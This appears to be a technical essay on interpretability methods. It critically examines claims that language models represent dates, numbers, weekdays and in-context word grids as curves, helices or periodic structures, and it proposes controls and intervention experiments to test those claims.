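Translation symmetry gives the same result for evenly spaced values. If the similarity between two dates depends only on how many days separate them, all neighbouring dates are equally far apart in the representation, so the path through them lengthens by the same amount each day. The two accounts agree on the dates, so the correlation does not favour either. It also does not show whether the distances come from an understanding of the calendar or from word counts.

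The accounts differ about very short distances. An exponential kernel falls in proportion to d, not d², so the length of a short step is about √(2d/σ). Halving the spacing between values doubles the number of steps but shortens each by only 29%, so the path becomes 41% longer. Its length grows without limit as the spacing shrinks, so the curve has no finite length. Truncation removes this problem because a sum of finitely many waves is smooth. That may be one reason Modell and colleagues usually had to project vectors to a few dimensions before distances behaved as predicted. They doubt that the discarded components were mostly noise, since these often had clear structure.

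An analyst can test for this by measuring the length of the path through every date and then through every tenth date. A smooth curve has nearly the same length either way, while an exponential kernel makes the denser path about three times as long. Noise also lengthens the denser path, so each vector should be an average over many prompts.

In GPT-2, Modell and colleagues found the years of the twentieth century in almost perfect order along a curve, but not evenly spaced. The distances fitted the scale log(2019 − year) much better than even spacing, with a correlation of 0.99, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, whereas translation symmetry would make them equal. Modell and colleagues chose the logarithm after even spacing had failed, so it needs testing on other models. But the uneven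 spacing is a better candidate for specific structure than the curve itself, because a generic account does not predict it.

Distance along a curve could also matter for what a model does. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted one curve through Llama-3.1-8B's average vectors for the seven weekdays and another through its average output probabilities. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, and the same comparison for months gave 0.89. Any two loops with the same order and fairly even spacing will have a correlation close to 1, so the weekday figure adds little beyond showing that both loops follow the calendar. When the researchers moved the vector smoothly along the curve at layer 28, the output also passed smoothly from one day to the next.

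That smoothness does not show that points between two days mean anything, because layer 28 is close to the output. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the same model's vectors along the weekday loop at layer 2 instead. The output barely changed near each day but changed rapidly between days, as if the model were switching among seven separate states.

They also tested whether the stretches between days represent time of day, since late Monday is close to Tuesday. Clock times shifted a day's vector by at most 6.3° around the loop, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Moving a vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move in a direction off the loop, from "early" to "late" or back, changed it by one to two hours.

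In 32,799 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday, the vectors at first seemed to fill the space between the days. Most of this spread came from context that moved all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shared shift, the vectors formed seven clusters. The ring between the clusters comes from the curve that researchers drew through seven points. The result may not carry over to colours or other continuous quantities, because weekdays are separate values.

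## Testing a claim that a representation is periodic

Weekdays repeat by definition, but whole numbers do not. Several studies nevertheless report that language models represent numbers with a period of 10, meaning that part of the vector for 7 returns at 17, 27 and 37. Smooth data produce waves of their own, so a wavy component is not enough to support such a claim. Four checks are more informative, starting with the cheapest:

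1. Double the range of values and see whether the wave keeps its length.
2. Look for the same period in how often each number occurs in text.
3. Train a probe to read the remainder after division by the period, and test it on numbers it has not seen.
4. Change the periodic part of the vectors and measure the effect on the model's answers.

### Changing the range

The components of a staircase with n values have periods of 2n, n, 2n/3 and so on, so doubling the range doubles every period. Suppose a model has a separate vector for each number up to 999, and that over the numbers 0 to 499, a staircase accounts for 95% of the variance and a circle with a period of ten accounts for the other 5%.

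| Source of the wave | Period, numbers 0–499 | Period, numbers 0–999 |
|---|---|---|
| Staircase, first wave | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Staircase, second wave | 500 | 1,000 |
| Staircase, third wave | 333 | 667 |
| Circle | 10 (components 5 and 6) | 10 (components 7 and 8) |

The circle's two components fall in rank as the range grows because the staircase keeps spreading out while the circle stays the same size. The analyst should therefore compare the components' periods rather than their ranks. Varying the number of components cannot replace this test because it leaves the staircase's waves unchanged.

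A Fourier transform allows the same test without PCA. For N vectors e(0), e(1) and so on, the power at period T is the squared length of

F(T) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · e^(−2πi·n/T).

If a period is real, doubling N doubles its power. Noise that is independent from number to number keeps the same power, so the ratio of the spike to the noise also doubles.

The exact length of the range also matters. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 when they analysed 360 numbers in GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model. With 361 numbers, the spike at period 2 disappeared. The discrete Fourier transform only tests waves that fit into the range a whole number of times. Waves of period 2 fit into 361 numbers 180.5 times, and the nearest wave tested captures only 41% of their power. The nearest wave captures 88% of the power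 for period 5 and 97% for period 10, which probably explains why those spikes survived. The length should therefore be a multiple of every candidate period. For periods 2, 5 and 10, lengths of 500 and 1,000 both work.

A break in the representation can also distort the comparison. GPT-J's first principal component jumps at 100, where numbers gain a third digit. Comparing 100–229 with 100–359 avoids this jump, but comparing 0–99 with 0–199 introduces it in the longer range.

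### The same spikes without a model

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined. The systems included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other designs, such as Mamba, and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. The same spikes appeared without any model, when they replaced each number's vector with the number's frequency in the training text.

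The likely reason is that people write round numbers more often than others. Round numbers are ten apart in any range, so these frequencies pass the range test. That test can rule out smoothness as the cause of a wave, but not the popularity of round numbers.

The three spikes are also not independent findings, because any pattern that repeats every ten numbers can contain waves with periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. If a system only distinguished multiples of ten from all other numbers, these five waves would be equally strong. A spike at period 2 is therefore weak evidence that a model represents whether a number is even.

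### Why a spike is not enough

To find out whether the spikes carry usable information, Fu and colleagues trained probes to read a number's remainder from its vector. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

Kappa is multiplied by 100, so 0 is chance accuracy and 100 is perfect accuracy. For period 10, a kappa of 85 means the probe predicts the last digit correctly about 87% of the time.

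The models compared had around 300 million parameters and were all trained on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. At period 10, the transformer reached a kappa of 85, and Gated DeltaNet, which carries information in a fixed-size memory, reached 78. At period 2, the scores were 96 and 95. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, stayed at chance for every period, although it had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer. The LSTM was trained with a different optimiser, but the transformer still reached 72 when trained with that optimiser.

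A theorem in the same paper explains how this can happen. If the numbers are sorted into T classes by their remainder when divided by T, the total power at period T and its harmonics equals N times the average squared distance of the class centres from the overall mean. When the power is zero, all the centres coincide, and a probe fitted by logistic regression can do no better than chance, although a hand-picked threshold still could if the classes were skewed in opposite directions.

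It is not sufficient, because the power depends only on the centres and not on how widely each class scatters around its own. The paper proves this with vectors that have a single entry:

e(n) = A · (last digit of n) + B · (n without its last digit).

Suppose a representation maps each integer from 0 to 999 to a single value, 5 times its last digit plus B times the number of complete tens in it. If B is 0.03, the numbers ending in 7 map to values between 35 and 38, well apart from the values for numbers ending in 6 or 8, and a probe can read every last digit. If B is 1, the numbers 57, 106 and 155 all map to 40, and no classifier can identify the last digit with more than 14.5% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The power at period 10 is exactly the same in both cases, and even when B is 1 it is about 2,500 times the power at neighbouring frequencies.

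Real vectors have many entries, so a probe can use directions in which the classes differ a lot and scatter little. Fu and colleagues measured the highest achievable ratio of variance between classes to variance within them, and found that the LSTM's was about a hundredth of the transformer's. The LSTM's spectrum also closely resembled the spectrum of the raw number frequencies, which suggests that its number vectors contain little beyond how common each number is. Variance within the classes was 8,569 times as large in the widest direction as in the narrowest. Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, reduced this figure to 1,048 and raised kappa to 85 at period 2 and 39 at period 10.

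### What makes the last digit readable

Fu and colleagues then kept the transformer fixed and varied the information it could learn from. This changed the probe's kappa at period 10 but hardly affected the spikes.

| What the transformer learned from | Kappa at period 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible at a time | 77.2 |
| At most 2 numbers visible at a time | 53.0 |
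| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Text in windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Text in windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Sequences of numbers taken from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number redrawn at random from the overall frequencies | Chance |

The last row shows most directly that number frequencies alone can produce the spikes. They are not enough to make the last digit readable, which the model evidently learns from both the words around a number and the other numbers nearby. Word2vec reached 29.3 on the same text, so co-occurrence alone produces some of the structure. But a similarity that only falls with distance, as it does for months and years, would not favor period 10 over other periods.

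In eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, kappa at period 10 was above 99. A high score at period 10 is more convincing when an unrelated period scores low. Remainders after division by 7 are a good control for most of these models, because kappa at that period is close to chance. In DeepSeek-V3, however, it is 84.4, which makes the model's high score at period 10 less convincing.

A model can also acquire the period from arithmetic. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition with numbers of up to nine digits, kappa was near perfect at periods 2, 5 and 10. The tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits, so each group of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, which favours periods that divide 1,000. When every number fitted into one token, the sums did not wrap around in this way, and the probes stayed near chance. Some of those networks still developed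 clear Fourier peaks, at frequencies that were unrelated to 2, 5 or 10 and varied with the random starting weights. In base 15, the probes could read the remainders for 3, 5 and 15, so the periods come from the way the numbers are written.

The remainder can be readable even if the ten classes don't form a circle, because they could lie in ten unrelated directions. Fu and colleagues tested for a circle separately, using a probe that maps each vector onto a circle and classifies it by angle. The probe identified the last digit 84% of the time for the model trained on long addition, and 11% of the time in the single-token case.

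### The number helix

The best-known positive case is the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to the representations of numbers in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They model the vector for a number a as a weighted sum of fixed directions, where the weights are a itself and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The result combines a line with several circles, rather than the single circle of an ordinary helix. One of its nine terms, the sine of period 2, is zero at every whole number.

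To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they replaced its vectors with the fitted ones. For example, in the problem 61 + 45, they might replace the vector for 61 with the helix's version of the vector for 23. If the helix contains the information needed for the sum, the score for 68 should rise. They averaged this rise over 100 pairs of problems and compared the helix with the full vector, the first nine principal components and a nine-term polynomial. The table gives the rise at the best layer.

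| Task | Full vector | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

A nine-term polynomial can fit a smooth trend across 100 numbers, but not a pattern that repeats ten times. Its poor results on addition and subtraction are therefore good evidence that the model uses the helix's fast waves for those tasks. On division by 5, however, the helix does no better than the polynomial.

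Two further checks support the result for addition. Removing the helix's directions harmed GPT-J's performance about as much as removing the whole vector. The fit also worked on held-out numbers, but not when Kantamneni and Tegmark first shuffled the order of the numbers. A stricter control would keep the smooth trend and replace the periods 2, 5 and 10 with others, such as 3, 7 and 9.

GPT-J's mistakes provide evidence that does not depend on fitting a shape. When it answered an addition problem with a wrong number, the answer was ten too low 45.7% of the time and ten too high 27.9% of the time. We would expect such errors if answers ten apart receive similar scores. But a model that worked out the tens and the units separately would make the same errors, so the errors support a period of 10 rather than a helix in particular.

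Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model adds by rotating these circles, as one turns a clock hand. They found components that take in the two numbers' helices and output a helix for the sum, but could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices. The helix for the sum also fitted Llama less well than the other two models, and they suspect that Llama uses additional methods.

The evidence for the slowest wave is much weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they are cautious about slow waves, and chose a period of 100 partly because people count in tens. Over the numbers 0 to 99, this wave completes only one cycle, and its sine has a correlation of −0.78 with a straight line. A line together with the sine and cosine of period 100 explains 82% of the variance of a 100-value staircase, which is not periodic.

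They also fitted a helix of period 100 to the numbers that do not end in 3, and found that the remaining numbers fell roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95. Any smooth curve through the numbers would pass this test. In Llama, where each number up to 999 is one token, a longer range of numbers would be more informative, because a helix with a true period of 100 would go around ten times.

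The same problem arises with the neurons that write the answer. Their effects on the scores for the answers 0 to 198 often had a period of 200. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this period may separate sums below 100 from larger ones. But 200 is also about the length of the range, so a gradual trend across the answers could produce the same period.

### Spirals in nuclear physics

In an earlier study, *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. The vectors for these numbers formed spirals in the leading principal components. The study offers two arguments that the spirals were not the phantom oscillations Shinn had described.

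The first is that a few components were enough to recover most of the network's accuracy. This shows that the leading components matter to the output, but it gives little evidence about why they are wavy. Projecting a staircase onto three components also keeps its values in order. The binding energy, which holds a nucleus together, changes mostly smoothly with the number of particles, so a generic curve could also preserve much of the accuracy.

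The second argument is that the components have richer structure than noise would produce, including a split between even and odd numbers. This is convincing for the split, because the third component separates even from odd proton numbers. If the components reflected only smoothness, a wave that alternates at every step would be among the last of more than a hundred. The split also has a physical explanation, since protons and neutrons tend to form pairs. However, it does not establish the origin of the spiral, because a generic curve with a separate direction for even and odd would produce both the spiral and the split.

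Kitouni and colleagues found that the spiral appeared only when binding energy was among the quantities to predict, so the task influences the shape. Without weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, the vectors instead formed a continuous curve of another shape, and the predictions were about as good. Their explanation is that circling the origin keeps the vectors short while leaving room between neighbours. The same reasoning would apply to many ordered quantities, so the spiral seems generic even though it is present in the vectors.

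They also fitted a helix to part of the range and changed its shape. Lengthening it shifted the predicted energies, and changing its radius sharpened or flattened the curve of energies for a fixed number of neutrons. Doubling its frequency produced two arcs instead of one. The output therefore depends on position around the helix, which is stronger evidence than either argument about PCA. But the original helix seems to make only about one turn over the fitted range, as a staircase's curve might. Repeating the PCA on half the proton numbers would show whether the length of a turn is fixed or shrinks with the range.

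### Two real frequencies in one plot

Even when a representation really is periodic, a plot of it can suggest structure that is not there. Modular addition means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number n, as with hours on a clock. Networks trained on this task often place the numbers on several circles, each with its own frequency. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) also reported three-dimensional curves resembling Lissajous figures in such networks and left them for future study.

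McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, explained these curves by taking the Fourier transform of each principal component. In a network for addition modulo 91, components 1 and 2 both completed 35 cycles as the input ran from 0 to 90, and components 3 and 4 both completed 8. Plotting the two components of either pair against each other gave a circle, while plotting component 1 against component 3 gave a Lissajous curve.

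The shape of that curve follows from arithmetic. Suppose we count through the numbers 0 to 90 in steps of 57, modulo 91. Each step advances the frequency-8 wave by 1/91 of a turn, because 8 × 57 is one more than 5 × 91. The same step moves the frequency-35 wave back by 7/91 of a turn, because 35 × 57 is seven less than 22 × 91. Apart from their phases, the two components therefore trace cos 7θ against cos θ, a curve that swings up and down seven times. They would trace the same curve even if the network used them for separate purposes, so the curve is not evidence of a link between them.

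*The Clock and the Pizza* also defines a circularity score. For each of the first four components, it finds the single frequency that accounts for the largest share of the component, then averages the four shares. A score of 1 means that all four components are pure waves. The score is useful for sorting plots but cannot establish that a period is real, because the components of any similarity kernel on a circle also score 1, and a long staircase scores about 0.81.

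Grouping neurons by frequency before PCA avoids plots that mix frequencies. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues did this for networks with n = 59 in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025). In three of their four designs, two components explained over 99% of a group's variance, and the points formed a disc. In the fourth, which keeps the two inputs separate at first, four components explained about 25% each, and the points formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Because these four variances are nearly equal, PCA's choice of axes is almost arbitrary, and any two-component plot shows only one of many possible projections of the torus.

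The grouping ensures that each plot contains mainly one frequency, so a clean disc is not independent evidence that the network relies on waves. To test whether it does, McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves. The networks still answered every problem correctly over a wide range of training settings.

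## Testing whether the model uses the shape

A shape can pass every observational check and still have no effect on the network's output. Showing that the model uses the shape therefore requires an intervention. McCracken and colleagues, for example, replaced real inputs with fitted waves. The usual interventions are ablation, which removes part of a vector, and patching, which replaces it with the corresponding part of another vector.

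Ablation and patching typically act on a subspace, which is the set of all linear combinations of a few chosen directions. If the columns of W are those directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the part of a vector h inside the subspace is WWᵀh. Ablation removes this part, leaving h − WWᵀh. Patching replaces it with the corresponding part of another vector g, giving h − WWᵀh + WWᵀg. The later layers then run as usual, and the researcher compares the outputs.

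### Three questions about a curve

Suppose a model's vectors for the numbers 1 to 150 lie along a curve in six dimensions. If ablating those dimensions hurts performance, the model depends on something stored there, but performance could drop just as much if the 150 vectors were scattered at random in the same six dimensions.

Patching can test whether position along the curve matters. The researcher replaces the six coordinates of the vector for 42 with those for 60 and checks whether the model behaves as if the number were 60. The random scatter could also pass this test, because each number would still have its own position.

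To test whether the particular bend matters, researchers have to change the curve's shape while keeping the numbers distinct and in order. Kitouni and colleagues did this by stretching the helix for proton numbers, but few other studies have.

Any intervention can create vectors that the network never produces by itself. Setting both coordinates of a centred ring to zero, or to their average, moves every point to the middle, where no real vector lies. Replacing them with the coordinates of a randomly chosen token is safer, because it removes the information but keeps each point on the ring.

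*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many common intervention methods push vectors away from their natural distribution. In its synthetic examples, such vectors activate normally hidden pathways and still produce the behaviour the researcher expected. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) calls this pernicious divergence, whereas harmless divergence lies in directions that do not affect later computation. In a real network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions succeed for the right reason, so a successful patch alone does not show that the model uses the shape.

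### A grid of sixteen words

A dispute about Llama-3.1-8B shows how hard these questions are to separate. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4-by-4 grid. They showed the model only the sequence of words from a random walk, in which each step moved to a word directly above, below or beside the last. They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to valid next words, which would average 0.19 if it guessed evenly among the 16.

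As the text got longer, accuracy rose, and the words' average vectors formed a grid in the top two principal components. Park and colleagues also measured the Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between neighbouring words on the grid. This energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. They concluded that the reorganisation "allows the model to perform well", but the timing is weak evidence, because a longer text could cause both changes separately.

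The researchers considered whether the model might just be copying neighbours it had already seen. In their version of this explanation, the model knows all of a word's neighbours once the word has appeared once or twice. With 25 distinct words, the one-appearance version predicts 98% accuracy after 100 words of context, but the real model improved slowly at first and then faster. This rules out flawless copying from one or two examples, but not copying that gets more reliable with each repetition.

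Park and colleagues also prove that if vectors minimise the energy while staying spread out in several directions, their leading principal components are the patterns that vary most slowly across the graph. For a square grid, these are two gradients at right angles, as in the simulated gene maps. Anything that gives neighbours similar vectors can therefore produce the grid, regardless of how the model solves the task.

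A component's rank doesn't show how important it is to the task. When the seven weekdays were placed on a ring in scrambled order, the top two components still showed the calendar order, and the new ring appeared in components 3 and 4. Yet with enough text, the model followed the new ring.

### How averaging neighbours draws the grid

Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that the grid is a byproduct. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about the preceding word into the current word's vector. Induction heads use that information to find what followed earlier occurrences of the current word. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" at the next "apple", which is always a valid next step in a walk on a grid.

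The previous-token heads also mix each word's vector with that of a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, word i ends up with roughly

ẽ(i) = e(i) + the mean of e(j) over the neighbours j of i.

Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector with 4,096 entries. PCA showed a shapeless cloud, but after one round of this mixing it showed a clear 4-by-4 grid.

The reason is easiest to see on a ring of 16 vectors of equal length, all at right angles. After centring, they have 15 components with equal variance, so PCA's choice of two is arbitrary and any two hold 13%. Now take a wave that goes around the ring k times. The average of its values at a point's two neighbours is its value at the point multiplied by cos(2πk/16). Adding that average to the original multiplies the whole wave by

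1 + cos(2πk/16).

The slowest wave grows by a factor of 1.92, and the fastest, which alternates at every step, disappears. Variance depends on the square of the factor, and the squared factors sum to 20, so the top two components now hold 2 × 1.92² / 20 = 37% of the variance. Further rounds strengthen the slow waves even more.

| Times around the ring | Before mixing | One round | Three rounds | Ten rounds |
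|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 37% | 61% | 91% |
| 2 | 13% | 29% | 30% | 8% |
| 3 | 13% | 19% | 8% | under 1% |
| 4 or more | 60% | 15% | 1% | under 1% |

After one round, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.67, words two steps apart have 0.17, and all other pairs have 0. These similarities are enough for PCA to produce a perfect ring, although the plot leaves out 63% of the variance.

The 4-by-4 grid gives nearly the same result, with 37% in the top two components. Park and colleagues noticed that the model's grid was wider in the middle and attributed this to the inner words appearing more often in the walk. The mixing formula counts every word once but still makes the two middle rows 24% wider than the outer ones.

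There is some direct evidence of mixing in the model. When "math" follows "plane", its vector tends to lie between the averages for the two words, and Arditi found the same for other pairs. But the formula simplifies what the model does. It adds the neighbour's vector unchanged, whereas a single head first passes that vector through a low-rank matrix, which cannot preserve all of it. The formula also replaces dozens of layers with one step.

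The formula also does not explain why the grid appears late. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the text, and each average covers a window of fixed size, so the amount of averaging does not increase as the text gets longer. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, offer a fuller account based on heads that attend to all earlier occurrences of certain words, such as the current word's neighbours. As the text gets longer, these heads average over more examples and get closer to the true mean of the neighbours. Each layer repeats the averaging and so favours the slow waves, as in the table.

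Yang and colleagues take the attention patterns as given, and report that their assumptions account for more than 70% of the connections in real models. However, the heads they describe generalise induction heads, and Arditi found that the grid remains without the strongest induction heads. Many weaker heads may do the averaging instead.

### Removing heads and removing the grid

Arditi scored all 1,024 attention heads in Llama for how closely they matched each of the two roles, then set the output of the highest-scoring ones to zero.

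| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the top two components |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random others | about 0.85 | – |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Intact |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |

The grid remained intact when accuracy was 0.40, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions. The model could still use it, since good predictions could require both the grid and the induction heads. Removing the previous-token heads cannot show whether the model relies on the grid or the grid is only a byproduct. Accuracy should fall if the model relies on the grid, but it should also fall if the grid is a byproduct, because the same heads contribute to both the grid and the predictions.

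A more direct test is to remove the grid while keeping the heads. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, combined the grid's components from ten walks into three directions and ablated them. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while ablating three random directions left it at 89.7%. So the grid's directions matter for accuracy, although the model can do much of the task without them.

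Ransome then checked whether this ablation only cancels the effect of the previous-token heads, which the post calls copy heads. Removing the top 32 heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing the subspace as well reduced it to 20%, close to chance. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how the heads contribute, rather than a side effect.

The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. The ablated directions are the ones along which the 16 words differ most, so removing them also makes the words harder to tell apart. The control removed three random directions out of 4,096, which contain almost none of those differences. A stricter control would leave the grid in place and remove lower components until it had removed as much of the variation between words as the ablation did.

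Park and colleagues had already tested whether position matters. They replaced a word's coordinates on the top components with those of another word and checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word. On the grid, this happened 57% of the time with two components and 68% with three, compared with 17% without an intervention. They say the components play some causal role but are not a full explanation. An induction circuit could also pass this test. If the patch makes "apple" look like "sand", the circuit will retrieve what followed "sand", wherever the two words lie in the plot.

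Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to distinguish knowledge of the whole graph from copying. They paired a walk on the grid with a walk on a ring that ended on the same word, then replaced the ring walk's final vector with the grid walk's. At layer 30 of 32, this transferred 99% of the preference for grid neighbours. The model also favoured neighbours whose link to the final word had not appeared in the ring walk.

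But the patched vector came from a grid walk of 1,400 words, which crosses each of the 24 links about 58 times on average. By layer 30, the vector may simply contain the answer that copying produced in that walk. The other intervention added the average difference between grid and ring vectors to new ring walks. This recovered 45% of the preference, compared with 2% or less for random directions and shuffled labels. The model therefore has a usable signal for which graph it is on, but that signal need not be the arrangement of words in the plot.

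Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inference about the graph work together, but one of their measurements is evidence against this. Their normalised energy should fall as the ring emerges, but it rose from 0.785 in short texts to 0.828 in long ones, with an uncertainty of 0.076.

### Asking the model to use the grid for something else

If the model can use the grid as a map, the grid should help it answer other questions about the same words. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation deployable in a context if it plays a causal role in the response, and inert if it doesn't. They tested OLMo-2-13B and three sizes of Gemma 3 on grids and lines of 16 and 25 words.

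In one test, the models continued a walk either directly or in a reply to a user who had supplied it. The geometry was equally good in both cases, but the models often failed in the reply. An induction circuit would have this weakness, because formatting tokens separate the walk from the reply, so the last word of the walk is no longer the current token.

In another test, the prompt gave the models a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two rows below it. On the 4-by-4 grid, they applied the one-step and two-step rules correctly about 40% of the time. Choosing at random among observed neighbours would give 33% on the one-step rule. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some models exceeded 75%, so applying the rule was not the main difficulty. Four reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on lines,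 but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

Lepori and colleagues describe the representations as largely inert. That may be too strong for the second test, because the grid was less distinct in the words' vectors when they appeared in the examples than during the walk. The grid may have been missing in the examples, rather than present and unused. Neighbour mixing predicts a weaker grid there, since the word before an example word is no longer its neighbour on the grid.

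### Along the curve or straight across

Moving a vector along a curve, then along a straight line between the same two ends, and comparing the results seems to test whether the bend matters to the model. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two paths for weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama-3.1-8B. Unlike the curved path, the straight path often made the model's answer jump between values that are not neighbours. On average, outputs along the straight path strayed 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs as those along the curve. In a similar experiment on representations of bell curves, *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that a straight path made the predicted distribution too wide halfway along.

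These results show that the path bends and that the bend affects the output, but almost any bend would produce them. On the four-step staircase of the first section, the midpoint between values 1 and 4 is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is equally far from all four values. A model that reads the nearest value would therefore not favor 2 or 3 there, whereas the path along the steps passes through both. The staircase's generic geometry is enough to make the straight path fail.

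Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a smooth sequence of outputs and searched for internal vectors that would produce it. The paths they found matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. For ages, the R² was only 0.47. This is better evidence for the shape because the search did not start from the curve, although it was confined to 32 leading components of the same activations.

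They repeated the steering on a 5-by-5 grid of words that the model had learned from a random walk. Moving along one axis of the fitted surface shifted the output through adjacent words and barely changed its position on the other axis. But copying would produce the same sequence if a vector close to a word's average makes the model act as if it were at that word.

### Moving a line break

The evidence that a model uses a curve is more convincing for character counts. Gurnee and colleagues ablated the leading components of the count in one early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Predictions got much worse when the next token was a line break and hardly changed otherwise. Ablating a random subspace of the same size had little effect. This selectivity suggests that the subspace is used mainly for counting, although a subspace found with PCA may also carry unrelated information.

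They also changed the count in the "aluminum" example, where the line has reached 42 of 50 characters. For a new count c, they computed

h′ = h − μ(42) + μ(c),

where μ(c) is the average vector of all tokens at count c. They did this in three neighbouring early layers, for the last two tokens, and kept the two counts six characters apart so that they stayed consistent. Changing only the six leading dimensions was enough to make the model break the line or continue it. A similar patch worked in a two-dimensional subspace for the number of characters remaining.

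So in Haiku, both the subspace and the position along the curve matter. These experiments didn't test the ripples separately, because ablation removed the slow and fast waves together, and each patch supplied a complete point from the natural curve, with its ripples in the right place. Six-dimensional vectors without ripples could have given the same results in both tests. Gurnee and colleagues argue that ripples help to separate neighbouring counts, which is a reason for a model to use them but doesn't show that it does.

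Todd and colleagues came closer to testing a particular shape. They confirmed that Llama-3.1-8B needs its three leading count dimensions, then trained a small add-on to the weights to bring the count vectors closer to an ideal helix. This training never used the model's predictions, yet the average error in placing a line break fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the correct line breaks reduced the error to 4.6 characters.

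The cleaner helix does not fully explain why the model counted better after training. Patching the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. Calendar arithmetic gave a similar result. Training towards ideal circles raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, but patching in the improved circles raised it only to 37.3%, and a random subspace did no better. Patching the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the gain. The training must therefore have improved something outside the geometry it targeted.

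The target helix's success is not evidence for or against ripples. The helix was also smooth, but the training constrained only three dimensions and could have left ripples in the others.

### An experiment on the ripples

A researcher could test whether a model uses the ripples by making the slow and fast waves indicate different counts. If the slow waves correspond to 60 characters and the fast waves to 65, the position of the line break will show how much the model relies on each.

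1. Choose a downloadable model and check that its full vectors ring, or train a small transformer on line breaks.
2. Fit a cosine and a sine for each wave to the average vectors from half of the documents, using every dimension.
3. In the other documents, take tokens at counts well away from both ends of the range. Subtract the fitted vector for the true count c, and add one whose slowest wave corresponds to c and whose faster waves correspond to c + 5. Leave the earlier line breaks alone, so that the model's estimate of the line width does not change.
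4. Find how many characters earlier the model now breaks the line.
5. Reverse the conflict, with the slowest wave at c + 5 and the faster ones at c.

The size of the shift is predictable if the model compares the edited vector with its natural curve by inner product, as the boundary heads in Haiku appear to do. If wave k has variance p(k), a small conflict of m characters should move the apparent count by

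m · (sum of k²p(k) over the faster waves) / (sum of k²p(k) over all waves).

Fast waves count for more because they change more with each character. If three waves are equally strong and the conflict is five characters, a model that uses all three should shift by 5 × 13/14, or 4.6 characters, while a model that uses only the slowest should not shift. In the reversed conflict, the predicted shifts are 0.4 characters for the first model and 5 for the second. The waves in a real curve would have unequal strengths, so the researcher should calculate the prediction from the measured variances before running the test.

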